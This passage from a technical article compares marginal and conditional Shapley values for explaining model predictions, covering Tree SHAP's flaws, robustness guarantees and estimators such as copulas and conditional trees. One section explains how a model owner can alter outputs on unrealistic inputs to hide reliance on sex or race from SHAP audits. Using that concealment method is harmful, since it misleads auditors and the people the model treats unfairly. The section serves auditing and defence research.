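Now suppose that the model ignores the second feature, so $b = (1, 0)$, and take $x = (1, 1)$ and $r = 0.9$. The conditional coalition values are 0, 1, 0.9 and 1. Feature 1 adds 1 if it joins first and 0.1 if it joins second, which averages to 0.55. Feature 2 adds 0.9 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, which averages to 0.45. Marginal draws give attributions of 1 and 0. Feature 2 gets credit under conditional draws because most of the output can be predicted from $x_2$ alone. The main dispute about conditional sampling is whether this credit is a fault.

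The term with $r$ transfers credit from one feature to the other. It is zero when the features are independent, and also when $b_2x_1 = b_1x_2$, so two features with equal coefficients and equal values keep their own credit however strong the correlation. The transfer can also widen the gap between the attributions. For the unusual input $x = (1, -1)$, with the other numbers unchanged, feature 1 gets 1.45 and feature 2 gets −0.45. The expected output given only $x_2 = -1$ is −0.9, so adding $x_1$ second raises it by 1.9.

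For more features, Chen and colleagues give the general rule for the expected values of the absent ones,

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S] = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S)$$

where $\mu$ is the vector of means and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. They also found that estimates from randomly sampled coalitions settle down more slowly as correlation rises. With independent features a linear model's estimates didn't vary at all, because a feature then adds the same amount to every coalition.

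A correlation has no direction, so the formula is the same whether the gene drives the disease or the disease alters the gene's activity. An analyst who knows the direction can use asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. Suppose the model uses only the disease variable, with coefficient 1, both variables equal 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Marginal draws give the gene 0 and the disease 1, ordinary conditional values are 0.45 and 0.55, and asymmetric conditional values are 0.9 and 0.1 if the gene is the cause. Restricting the orders would not change the marginal values here, because each feature adds the same amount in either order.

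### Coalition values that fit together

The coalition values are supposed to be predictions from partial information, and probability theory restricts how such predictions can relate to one another. Read a classifier's output $f_y(x)$ as an estimate $q(y \mid x)$ of the probability of class $y$. A prediction from the features in $S$ alone is then an estimate $q(y \mid x_S)$, and the law of total probability requires that

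$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\; q(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S}).$$

The right-hand side is the model's output averaged over conditional draws. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given model and data distribution, this average is the only value function that satisfies the laws of probability. They prove the same for regression models, which estimate an average outcome. They call such a value function consistent with the data distribution.

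Predictions that use only feature 1 should average to the prediction that uses no features, so the average of $v(\{1\})$ over the values feature 1 takes in the data should equal $v(\emptyset)$. The earlier model multiplies two binary features that are always equal, each 1 half the time, so its average output is 0.5. With marginal draws, $v(\{1\})$ is 0.5 when $x_1 = 1$ and 0 when $x_1 = 0$, so its average is only 0.25. With conditional draws, these values are 1 and 0, so the average is 0.5, as required.

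Some other rules are consistent with an imaginary distribution. Drawing each absent feature separately from its own column is consistent with one in which all features are independent, and using a fixed baseline is consistent with one in which every data point equals the baseline. The theorem also doesn't determine which real population to use. The same applicant can get different attributions from the same bank model depending on whether the reference data cover the whole country or one city.

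### Models that agree on the data

Training data can't distinguish between two models that give the same output for every real case. Frye and colleagues show that there are always many such models when the features obey constraints. Let $\Psi(x) = 0$ for all real data, as with $\Psi = \text{BMI} - \text{weight}/\text{height}^2$. One can add any multiple of $\Psi$ to any of the model's inputs, for example

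$$\tilde f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = f(x_1 + c\,\Psi(x),\, x_2, \dots, x_n),$$

and every real case still gets its old output, because the added term is zero. With $n$ inputs and $n - d$ constraints there are $n(n-d)$ multipliers to choose freely. For a table of height, weight and BMI that makes three, and the real freedom is larger, since $c$ could itself vary with $x$.

A conditional value function averages $f$ over real data points only. If two models agree on all of those points, they have the same $v(S)$ for every coalition and so the same Shapley values. Marginal draws break the constraints, so $\Psi$ is no longer zero and the choice of $c$ affects the explanation. The four models below illustrate the size of this effect for the two binary features that are always equal. Each model outputs 1 when both features are 1 and 0 when both are 0, and the explained input is $(1, 1)$. The marginal draws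 take absent values jointly from a random row.

| Model | Marginal credit for $x_1$, $x_2$ | Conditional credit for $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$ | 5.5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The marginal explanation is strangest for the last model, whose attributions are at least ten times as large as the 0.5 they must add up to, even though the model is indistinguishable from $x_1$ on real cases. The first two rows are harder to judge because these models do read different columns, and someone who wants to know which column a model reads can't learn it from conditional attributions.

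*Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) argues that the marginal expectation is not well defined when one feature's value rules out some values of another. The data do not determine the regression function at the excluded combinations, so there is no correct output to average there.

### A model that has learned the true probabilities

The conditional value function has a simple meaning when the model is as good as it can be. Suppose $f_y(x)$ equals the true probability $p(y \mid x)$ of the label. Then

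$$v(S) = \int p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\; p(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\, dx_{\bar S} = p(y \mid x_S).$$

In the loan example, $v(\{\text{age}\})$ becomes the actual default rate among 24-year-olds, and $v(\{\text{age, income}\})$ becomes the rate among 24-year-olds who earn $30,000. The bracket in the Shapley formula becomes $p(y \mid x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - p(y \mid x_S)$, which is how much the probability of default changes when we learn the value of feature $i$. Credit then measures how well a feature predicts the label, and the formula no longer depends on the model.

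Covert and colleagues extend this to whole datasets. Let $v(S)$ be minus the average log loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to the true label. For an optimal classifier, $v(S)$ equals the mutual information between the features in $S$ and the label, plus a constant. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, so the Shapley values divide up the information the features provide about the label.

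Real models only approach this limit, and Covert and colleagues call the assumption optimistic. For an imperfect model, the gap is

$$v(S) - p(y \mid x_S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_y(X) - p(y \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

the model's average error among cases that share the known values. Errors that cancel within the group do no harm. If the model overstates the risk of all 24-year-olds by five points, $v(\{\text{age}\})$ is five points too high as a default rate, though it is still the correct average of what the model outputs for them.

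### Checking against 1,024 retrained models

Frye and colleagues tested the limit on the Drug Consumption data from the public UCI repository. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had ever taken LSD from 10 yes-or-no features, such as whether they had taken mushrooms or ecstasy. The forest was right for 82.2% of the test cases, compared with about 57% for always guessing the more common answer.

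Ten binary features allow exact conditional draws. For each coalition, the authors randomly picked a person in the test set who matched the explained person on every known feature, and ran the forest on that person's complete record. For marginal draws, they picked any person in the test set and ran the forest on a record that combined the explained person's known answers with the other person's remaining answers. They then averaged the Shapley values over the test data. A feature's average is its share of the model's accuracy, defined here as the chance of being right when each label is drawn at random from the forest's predicted probabilities.

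For comparison, they trained a separate forest on each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets of the features and used its accuracy as the subset's value. An optimal model trained on $x_S$ outputs $p(y \mid x_S)$, which is also the limit of the conditional value function, so the two calculations should agree if the forests are good enough.

The conditional values of the single fixed forest matched the values from retraining, while the marginal values did not. This is good evidence that an ordinary model can be close enough to the limit for the interpretation to hold, at least on a small table where the draws are exact. But the 1,024 retrained forests measure how useful each drug is for predicting LSD use, so an analyst who wanted to know how the original forest combines its inputs would need a different test.

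### Tree SHAP is not a conditional method

The Drug Consumption test also included Tree SHAP, the SHAP software's fast algorithm for tree models, in the path-dependent version that needs no background data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) classes it as a conditional method. But its values roughly followed the marginal ones, though it gave more credit to the most predictive feature and somewhat less to the others. Frye and colleagues' explanation is that trees tend to split on the most predictive features first, and the algorithm gives more credit to features used in early splits.

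*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) gives a small example in which Tree SHAP fails to compute the correct conditional average. Six rows contain two binary features: $(0,0)$ twice, $(0,1)$ once, $(1,0)$ once and $(1,1)$ twice. A tree splits on $x_1$ at the top and on $x_2$ below. Suppose only $x_2 = 0$ is known. Three rows have $x_2 = 0$, and $x_1$ is 0 in two of them, so the correct conditional average is $\tfrac{2}{3}f(0,0) + \tfrac{1}{3}f(1,0)$. Tree SHAP starts at the top, where $x_1$ is unknown, and weights the two branches by the number of training rows in each, three and three. It uses $x_2 = 0$ only further down, after setting these weights, so it returns the marginal average, $\tfrac{1}{2}f(0,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}f(1,0)$.

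If $x_1$ is the known feature, the same tree gives the conditional average, because the algorithm follows the known branch first and counts only the rows in it. Tree SHAP therefore mixes the two value functions according to where each feature sits in the tree. Suppose the tree computes $f = x_1 + x_2$ on these six rows, and we explain the input $(1, 1)$. The features have identical roles in the function and in the data, so marginal and conditional draws both give each of them 0.5. Tree SHAP gives 0.58 to $x_1$ and 0.42 to $x_2$. If the tree splits on $x_2$ first, it computes the same function, but the two attributions are swapped.

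Conditional Shapley values are the same for any two models that agree on the data. Tree SHAP fails even the much weaker requirement that models agreeing on every possible input receive the same attributions. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function but whose features Tree SHAP ranks differently on a sizable part of the data. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), a feature's attribution has opposite signs in two trees with identical predictions. The 2023 paper also shows that Tree SHAP need not converge to the marginal or the conditional values, however large the dataset. Covert and colleagues list Tree SHAP as consistent with no data distribution.

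Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, measured the size of the error. They trained a forest on 10,000 simulated points with five normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.7 between each pair, so that they could calculate the true conditional values. For each of 1,000 new points, they added up the relative errors of the five attributions. The total averaged 3.31 for Tree SHAP, or about 66% per feature, and 0.90 for an estimator they developed that also uses the tree's leaves. Relative errors exaggerate mistakes about attributions close to zero, but Tree SHAP was also less accurate at ranking. It correctly identified 86% of the highest and lowest attributions, compared with 94% for the other estimator. Tree SHAP did well when the features were independent but fell behind as the correlation rose.

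*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) warned that the algorithm accounts for some dependence but can be highly inaccurate. Marginal draws, the default in recent releases according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), at least measure a well-defined quantity.

### When few cases resemble the explained one

Exact matching requires other cases with the same known values. The Drug Consumption data have only 1,024 possible records, but incomes and debts in dollars rarely repeat. If each of the loan applicant's values is unique in the dataset, the applicant's own row is the only match once any feature is known, so $v(S) = 30\%$ for every coalition except the empty one. The first feature to join then gets all 20 points. Each feature joins first a third of the time, so age, income and debt each get 6.7 points, however the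 model uses them. Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out this failure of exact matching. Practical methods avoid it by using similar cases or fitting a model of the distribution.

A better estimator does not remove the whole difficulty. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, rewrite the conditional value function as

$$v(S) = \int f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\, \frac{p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})}{p(x_S)}\, dx'_{\bar S}.$$

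Dividing by $p(x_S)$ magnifies the influence of rare cases when the observed values are themselves rare. Suppose one loan applicant in 10,000 is 97 years old. Two versions of the bank's model both predict 30% for a particular 97-year-old and agree on all younger applicants, but the first predicts 10% for the remaining 97-year-olds and the second predicts 60%. The models' average predictions differ by at most 0.005 percentage points, too little for an ordinary accuracy test to detect. Yet $v(\{\text{age}\})$ for this applicant is about 10% under the first model and 60% under the second.

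Yeh and colleagues turn this into a formal requirement. If the difference between two models, multiplied by the data density, is at most $\epsilon$ at every point, their coalition values should differ by at most a fixed multiple of $\epsilon$. They prove that neither the conditional value function nor a fixed baseline meets this requirement. Their proof concerns regions where data are rare but do occur, so it doesn't contradict the argument about models that agree on the data, which *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) restates for changes outside the data distribution. In practice, one often can't tell from a finite dataset whether an empty region has rare data or lies outside the distribution.

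An experiment on census data also tested this, using a network trained to predict high income from features that included sex. The network was then fine-tuned to reverse the effect of sex on unrealistic inputs while keeping the same predictions for over 99% of test cases. The credit for sex fell by more than half under two estimates of the conditional values, and further under marginal draws. One estimate relied on a learned approximation of the data density. The other used a surrogate model, a second network trained to predict the first one's output from partial inputs, and the surrogate itself was fine-tuned. The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof because both results may be due as much to errors in estimating the conditional average as to the average itself.

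## Wrong and manipulated explanations under marginal draws

Showing that an explanation is wrong requires knowing the right one. Frye and colleagues used synthetic data to build a case where the right explanation is known. They then showed that the same weakness in marginal draws lets a model's owner hide the model's reliance on a sensitive feature.

### Outliers made by splicing

The synthetic dataset has 10,000 points with 20 features each. A hidden coin flip gives each point a value of 0 or 1. In 99% of the points, all 20 features are noisy readings of that value, so they are all near 0 or all near 1. The remaining 1% are outliers, whose first five features are noisy readings of the opposite value. An outlier might have its first five features near 1 and the other fifteen near 0.

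Frye and colleagues generated eight such datasets, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 to 0.15, and trained an isolation forest on each. An isolation forest splits the data at random and identifies outliers as the points that end up alone after few splits. Each forest classified its points with 100% accuracy.

An outlier is unusual because its first five features disagree with the other fifteen, so a correct explanation should give the five largest Shapley values to those five. The researchers counted anything else as an error. They knew the exact distributions, so neither kind of draw involved estimation. With marginal draws, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The error rate with conditional draws was far lower at every noise level. For one outlier, marginal draws gave feature 7, which is ordinary, more credit than features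 2, 4 and 5.

This test is strict because an explanation fails if even one feature is misplaced. Guessing five features at random would succeed only once in 15,504 tries, so many of the failed explanations were probably close. But a reader who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which feature is misplaced.

The errors arise because splicing itself creates outliers. Suppose an outlier has 20 features, with the first five at 1 and the rest at 0, and the coalition is features 6 to 10. These are all 0, which is not unusual. A marginal draw copies the other fifteen features from a random row, and in half of all rows they are near 1. The spliced input then has five values at 0 and fifteen near 1, the same five-to-fifteen split as a real outlier. The coalition therefore gets a high outlier score even though it contains none of the odd features.

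Frye and colleagues confirmed this by plotting the forest's outputs. For coalitions with none of the first five features, the outputs under conditional draws matched those for real data, while the outputs under marginal draws had a very different distribution. The mismatch was similar for coalitions with all five.

A simplified calculation shows how much credit goes astray. Ignore the noise and the rare outliers in the background data, and suppose the forest's score $g(k)$ depends only on how many features, $k$, differ from the other $20 - k$. Then $g(k) = g(20-k)$. If the coalition has $a$ odd features and $b$ ordinary ones, a marginal draw leaves $a$ ones among zeros half the time and $b$ zeros among ones the other half, so

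$$v(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}g(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}g(b).$$

The five odd features together contribute $\tfrac12[g(5) - g(0)]$, and the fifteen ordinary ones contribute the same amount, $\tfrac12[g(15) - g(0)]$. Each group gets half the credit, so each odd feature gets 10% and each ordinary one gets 3.3%.

With conditional draws, the score stays low as long as the known features agree, because the absent ones almost always match them. It jumps when the coalition first contains both an odd and an ordinary feature, since only outliers have that combination. Whichever feature completes the pair gets all the credit. In a random order, the first feature is ordinary with probability 15/20, in which case an odd feature completes the pair. The odd features therefore share 75% of the credit, or 15% each, and each ordinary feature gets 1.7%.

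The odd features lead by nine to one with conditional draws and by only three to one with marginal draws. Both leads would pass the test in this idealized case. A real isolation forest splits at random, so its scores for spliced inputs vary with which features conflict, and that variation can more easily overturn the smaller lead.

### Negative shares of accuracy

As in the Drug Consumption test, a feature's average Shapley value over labeled data is its share of the model's accuracy (the average probability the model gives to the true label). A negative share seems to mean that the feature makes the model worse.

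Frye and colleagues constructed a small example in which marginal draws produce a negative share for a useful feature. They suggest thinking of its two binary features as the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment, with death as the outcome. Half the patients are severely ill. Taking the 90% in their diagram to mean that treatment matches severity in 90% of cases, the population looks like this:

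| Severity | Treatment | Share of patients | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Light | 45% | 20% |
| Mild | Intensive | 5% | 10% |
| Severe | Light | 5% | 90% |
| Severe | Intensive | 45% | 80% |

Intensive treatment goes with a death rate 10 points lower at either level of severity. Yet 73% of intensively treated patients die, compared with 27% of the others, because most of them are severely ill. A decision tree learned these death rates exactly. Its accuracy for each coalition works out as follows:

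| Known features | Marginal draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Treatment | 0.477 | 0.606 |
| Severity | 0.717 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.694 | 0.694 |

The Shapley formula then gives treatment a share of −0.023 with marginal draws and +0.054 with conditional draws. Severity gets 0.217 and 0.140.

The 0.477 arises because marginal draws don't account for who gets intensive treatment. When only the treatment is known, a marginal draw takes the severity of a random patient, so mild and severe cases count equally. The average output for an intensively treated patient is then 45%, midway between 10% and 80%, although the true death rate in this group is 73%. The prediction is below 50% for a group in which most patients die, so it does worse than a coin flip.

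Marginal draws also make severity alone look better than both features together. For mild cases, the average output is 15%, although the true rate is 19%. This measure of accuracy gives overconfident predictions a higher score, so the error raises the score for severity alone.

For a model that has learned the true probabilities, conditional draws can never give a negative share. The coalition value in the example is $p(y \mid x_S)$, and its average over the data is

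$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_y p(y \mid x_S)^2\Bigr].$$

Learning feature $i$ splits each group of similar cases into subgroups. The subgroups' probabilities average to the probability for the whole group, and the average of several squares is at least the square of their average. The gain in accuracy is the variance among the subgroups,

$$V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S) = \sum_y \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}\bigl(p(y \mid x_{S \cup \{i\}}) \mid x_S\bigr)\bigr] \ge 0.$$

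Every term in the Shapley average is therefore zero or positive. An imperfect model has no such guarantee.

The example is convincing about shares of accuracy, but less so about individual predictions. For a severely ill patient who received intensive treatment, the treatment lowers the predicted risk of death by 5 points under marginal draws and raises it by 11 under conditional draws. The marginal figure is more useful to someone who wants to know how the tree uses the treatment column.

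The same problem appears in real data. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on the Abalone dataset to predict from eight measurements whether a shellfish was younger or older than the median age, and it was right 78% of the time. Marginal draws gave one feature a large negative share of the accuracy, whereas all the conditional shares were positive. Seven of the eight measurements are lengths and weights of the same animal, so they are tightly correlated. Splicing can therefore produce an abalone whose shell weighs more than the whole animal. The true probabilities are unknown here and the researchers had to estimate the conditional draws, so this is weaker evidence than the decision tree example.

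### Hiding a sensitive feature

A dishonest model owner can also exploit the spliced inputs by choosing what the model outputs for inputs that never occur in practice. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that relied only on race or gender for real cases but behaved differently on artificial ones, which made them look harmless to LIME and SHAP. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) compares this to the diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. It proposes drawing the replacement values from generators fitted to the training data as a defense.

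Frye and colleagues explain in general terms why concealment is possible. Suppose the other features determine a person's sex, $x_1$, so that $x_1 = \tilde\Psi(x_2, \dots, x_n)$ for everyone in the data. In census data, for instance, anyone whose relationship column says "husband" is almost certainly male. Substituting this expression for $x_1$ in the model gives

$$\tilde f(x_2, \dots, x_n) = f\bigl(\tilde\Psi(x_2, \dots, x_n),\, x_2, \dots, x_n\bigr).$$

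The new model gives every real person the same output as the old one, so it treats men and women exactly as before. But the new model doesn't use sex as a feature, so the Shapley value of sex is zero with marginal draws. Conditional attributions stay the same because the two models agree on the data. A person's sex still helps predict their other features, and therefore the model's output.

They tested this on the Census Income data, which cover 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. A neural network used 13 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with 85% accuracy. The researchers then trained it further with a penalty on how much its output changed when only the sex entry was switched. The altered network had the same accuracy and made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases.

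The credit for sex fell to zero with marginal draws, but with conditional draws the two networks had similar explanations and sex kept its credit. The researchers estimated the conditional draws with a generative model, which learns to produce realistic data. They trained this model on the census data alone, so altering the network could not affect it.

The zero is a fair answer if the auditor is asking whether the altered network uses the sex column. But it is badly misleading as evidence that the network has stopped treating men and women differently, since nearly all its predictions are unchanged.

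### Altering the model where data are rare

Conditional draws may not be safe from manipulation, despite the result of the census test. In the earlier census experiment, Yeh and colleagues altered a network where they estimated that data were rare, and the conditional credit for sex fell by more than half.

They had biased the original network by adding a small amount to the recorded income according to sex, and checked that altering the network had not removed this bias from the real cases. The two networks' predicted probabilities differed by 0.01 on average where they made the same prediction, and by 0.07 in the 1% of cases where they did not. The fall in credit was similar over five runs with different splits of the data.

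The altered surrogate model in that experiment would also have been hard for an auditor to detect from its error alone, because its mean squared error on validation data fell only from 0.0278 to 0.0277.

Their proof doesn't depend on estimation. It uses the model $f(x) = x_1$ with two independent normal features, and explains an input with $x_1 = 0$ and an extreme value for $x_2$. The altered model adds a constant $C$ whenever $x_2$ has exactly that value. Every conditional draw for the coalition $\{2\}$ keeps this value, so the model's output increases by $C$ on each draw and the coalition value rises from 0 to $C$. The data density at the extreme value can be arbitrarily low.

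### What the guarantees require

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a guarantee that at first seems to contradict this. With exact conditional draws, two models $f$ and $f'$ satisfy

$$|v_f(S) - v_{f'}(S)| \le \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} |f(x) - f'(x)|$$

for every coalition, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all inputs that can occur. The proof is simple: the change in the coalition value is an average of changes on inputs in $\mathcal{X}$, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A Shapley value averages differences between two coalition values, so it can change by at most twice that maximum. If two versions of the bank's model never differ by more than 1 percentage point for any possible applicant, no attribution can differ by more than 2 points. For marginal draws, the maximum has to cover impossible inputs too, where the models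 may differ enormously.

Lin and colleagues checked this with four simulated features, two of which were identical. They compared two logistic regressions, one with coefficients of 5 and 0 on the identical features and the other with 0 and 5, so the models agreed on all real data. The models' Shapley values were nearly the same with conditional draws but could differ a lot with marginal draws. When they lowered the correlation between the two features, the models began to disagree on real data and the advantage of conditional draws shrank.

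The proof by Yeh and colleagues is consistent with this guarantee. An extreme value of $x_2$ is rare but possible, so the largest difference between their two models on possible inputs is $C$, and the coalition value changes by exactly $C$. They show that conditional draws fail their density-weighted requirement, under which a large change to a rare case counts as small.

Another result from Lin and colleagues covers models that agree on only some of the data. Choose any region of the input space, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the models inside it. If $Q$ is the probability that a filled-in input lands in the region, and no output is larger than $B$ in absolute value, then

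$$|v_f(S) - v_{f'}(S)| \le \delta\, Q + 2B\,(1 - Q).$$

This bound holds for both marginal and conditional draws, but $Q$ can be very different for the two, and it also depends on the known values. Suppose the region contains everyone younger than the 97-year-old loan applicant. The two versions of the bank's model agree there, so $\delta = 0$. If the coalition contains only income, most draws land in the region and the bound is useful. Once age is known, every conditional draw is another 97-year-old, so $Q = 0$ and the bound gives no information. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proves more generally that if two models are close only in a region that holds less than 100% of the probability, even 99.9%, neither their marginal nor their conditional coalition values need be close.

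Conditional draws still limit the average change in $v(S)$. For any coalition, the change is at most the average of $|f - f'|$ over cases that share the known values. Averaging this bound over all explained inputs gives the average of $|f - f'|$ over the whole dataset. In the earlier example of two normal features with correlation 0.9, suppose two models output probabilities and agree within the band that holds 99.7% of the data. With conditional draws, the value of a one-feature coalition can change by at most 0.003 on average. With marginal draws, the limit is 0.34, because 34% of the spliced inputs fall outside the band.

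The results differ in how they measure the closeness of two models:

| The models are close in this sense | Are conditional coalition values close? | Are marginal coalition values close? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference on inputs that can occur (Lin and colleagues) | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Largest difference multiplied by data density (Yeh and colleagues) | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
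| Largest difference in a region with less than 100% of the probability (*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*) | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Average difference over the data | On average, but not for every input | Not necessarily |

An auditor with a test set can estimate the average difference but not the largest one, which may occur in a case that the test set lacks. A high rate of matching predictions is even less informative. The networks in the first census test agreed on 98.5% of yes-or-no predictions, but this does not limit how far apart their probabilities were. The guarantee from Lin and colleagues therefore does not explain why sex kept its credit in that test, which remains an experimental finding about one dataset and one kind of alteration.

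The average limit is more informative about the second census test. The two networks' probabilities differed by about 0.011 on average, so with exact conditional draws any feature's average attribution over the whole population could change by at most about 0.02. Yeh and colleagues report each feature's share of the total credit for 100 people of the same sex, so their figures can't be compared directly with this limit. The added bias was small, so a change of 0.02 might be enough to halve the credit for sex. If it wasn't, errors in the estimated draws must account for part of the fall.

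All these guarantees for conditional draws assume exact draws, which are rarely available for real data, so it matters who fits the estimator. An auditor who trains a generative model on independently collected data leaves the owner of the explained model much less to manipulate than an auditor who accepts a ready-made surrogate.

Protection against altered models also has a price, because conditional explanations can be less stable when the input changes slightly. If a model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, Lin and colleagues show that the same limit applies to coalition values with marginal draws. With conditional draws the limit rises to $L + 2BM$, where $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the absent features shifts as the known values change. For two normal features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho \ge 0$, their formula gives

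$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1 - \rho^2}},$$

which is 0 for independent features, 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.54 at 0.9. These are worst-case limits, and the changes in their simulations were much smaller. But conditional explanations did change more than marginal ones. Two nearly identical loan applicants could therefore get noticeably different explanations, most of all when the features are strongly correlated.

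A model's owner can sometimes conceal a feature's importance without altering the model's outputs. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that the SHAP importance of a protected feature such as race depends on how the data encode it, for example on which groups share a category. The owner can choose the encoding that makes the feature look least important. More realistic draws would not prevent this, because the owner has changed the feature itself.

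## Estimating the conditional distribution or its average

With real data, an analyst has to use a table of past cases to estimate conditional draws. A model with $n$ features needs $2^n - 2$ such estimates, one for every coalition except the empty and the full one. A model with eight features therefore needs 254, and one with fourteen needs 16,382.

Exact matching does not help when the explained input's values are unique in the data. As in the loan example, the first feature added is then assigned all the credit, so averaging over orderings gives each feature the same share, $(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)])/n$.

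Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with the model $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, three independent normal features and the input $(3, -3, 10)$. The output is 60 and the average output is 0, so the correct attributions are 30, 30 and 0. Exact matching gives 20 to each feature, including $x_3$, which the model does not use.

One way around the problem is to estimate the conditional distribution, draw values from it and average the model's outputs. The other is to estimate the average output directly with regression.

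### Drawing from similar cases

The simplest repair is to accept near matches. Aas, Jullum and Løland, whose *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* appeared in a journal in 2021, weight every training case by its similarity to the explained input on the known features. For training case $x^{(i)}$, the distance and the weight are

$$D_i = \sqrt{\frac{(x_S - x_S^{(i)})^\top\, \Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - x_S^{(i)})}{|S|}}, \qquad w_i = e^{-D_i^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

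where $\Sigma_{SS}$ is the covariance matrix of the known features and $\sigma$ is a bandwidth that the analyst chooses. The coalition value is the weighted average of $f(x_S, x^{(i)}_{\bar S})$ over the cases with the largest weights, enough of them to cover, for example, 95% of the total weight.

Suppose only the loan applicant's age of 24 is known, ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, and $\sigma = 0.2$. A 25-year-old then has a distance of 0.1 and a weight of 0.88. A 28-year-old has a weight of 0.14, and a 34-year-old has a weight of about 0.000004. The inputs are still spliced, but only mildly, because the income and debt now come from somebody about the applicant's age.

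The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how much weight less similar cases receive. A very large $\sigma$ weights all cases equally, which amounts to sampling from the marginal distribution, and a very small one amounts to exact matching. No setting works well when many features are known. If a tenth of 1,000 training cases are close to the applicant on any one feature and the features are unrelated, only about one case is close on three of them. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* that including less similar cases enlarges the sample but breaks the dependence that the method was meant to keep. The distance also requires numbers, so an analyst has to recode categories such as occupation.

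Unusual inputs are especially hard. Yeh and colleagues smoothed their example by placing a narrow normal distribution around each data point. Since no other case has an $x_3$ anywhere near 10, knowing $x_3$ still nearly identifies the explained input, and $v(\{3\})$ is close to 60. Both $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are close to 30, and any pair gives about 60. The Shapley values are then 15 for each of the features the model uses and 30 for the one it ignores, which is worse than with exact matching. In their experiment, the credit for $x_3$ fell to near zero only with more than 10,000 data points.

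### Formulas for normal features, and copulas

An assumption about the shape of the data replaces thousands of estimates with a few. If the features are jointly normal with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then so are the absent features given the known ones. Their mean follows the rule that Chen and colleagues give for correlated features, and their covariance is

$$\Sigma_{\bar S \bar S} - \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{S \bar S}.$$

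For 20 features, the analyst needs 20 means and 210 variances and covariances. These 230 numbers determine all the million or so conditional distributions.

Incomes and debts are not normally distributed, and a normal distribution fitted to them can produce negative debts. Aas, Jullum and Løland therefore also proposed a Gaussian copula, which assumes normality only for the dependence between features. As Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *shapr*, the procedure first converts each value to its percentile and then to the normal score at that percentile. It then draws scores for the absent features with the normal formulas, and converts each draw back using the percentiles of its own column.

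For example, an applicant whose income is at the 90th percentile has a normal score of 1.28. If the scores for income and debt have a correlation of 0.6, the applicant's debt score has mean 0.77 and standard deviation 0.8. A draw of 0.77 corresponds to the 78th percentile, so the sampled debt is the 78th percentile of the debt column.

A Gaussian copula handles skewed features well but can't capture every kind of dependence. For example, the normal scores of the sine and cosine of a random angle are uncorrelated, so a Gaussian copula treats the two features as independent and produces the same impossible pairs as marginal draws. Vine copulas are more flexible because they build the joint dependence from many two-feature copulas, each of which can have its own shape. For overall importance scores, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* proves that the bias from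 a wrong copula is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the true copula is from the closest one in the assumed family.

### Conditional trees

In 2020, Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas introduced a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For each coalition, it fits a decision tree that predicts all the absent features together from the known ones. At each step, a significance test picks the known feature to split on, and the tree stops growing when no split is significant. To explain a case, the analyst finds its leaf and draws the absent values from the training cases there.

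With only age known, such a tree might split at 30 and again at 55. The 24-year-old applicant would then get the income and debt of a random person under 30. Both values come from the same person, so they are consistent with each other. The method works for both categorical and numerical features, but it needs a new tree for every coalition.

### An autoencoder with two encoders

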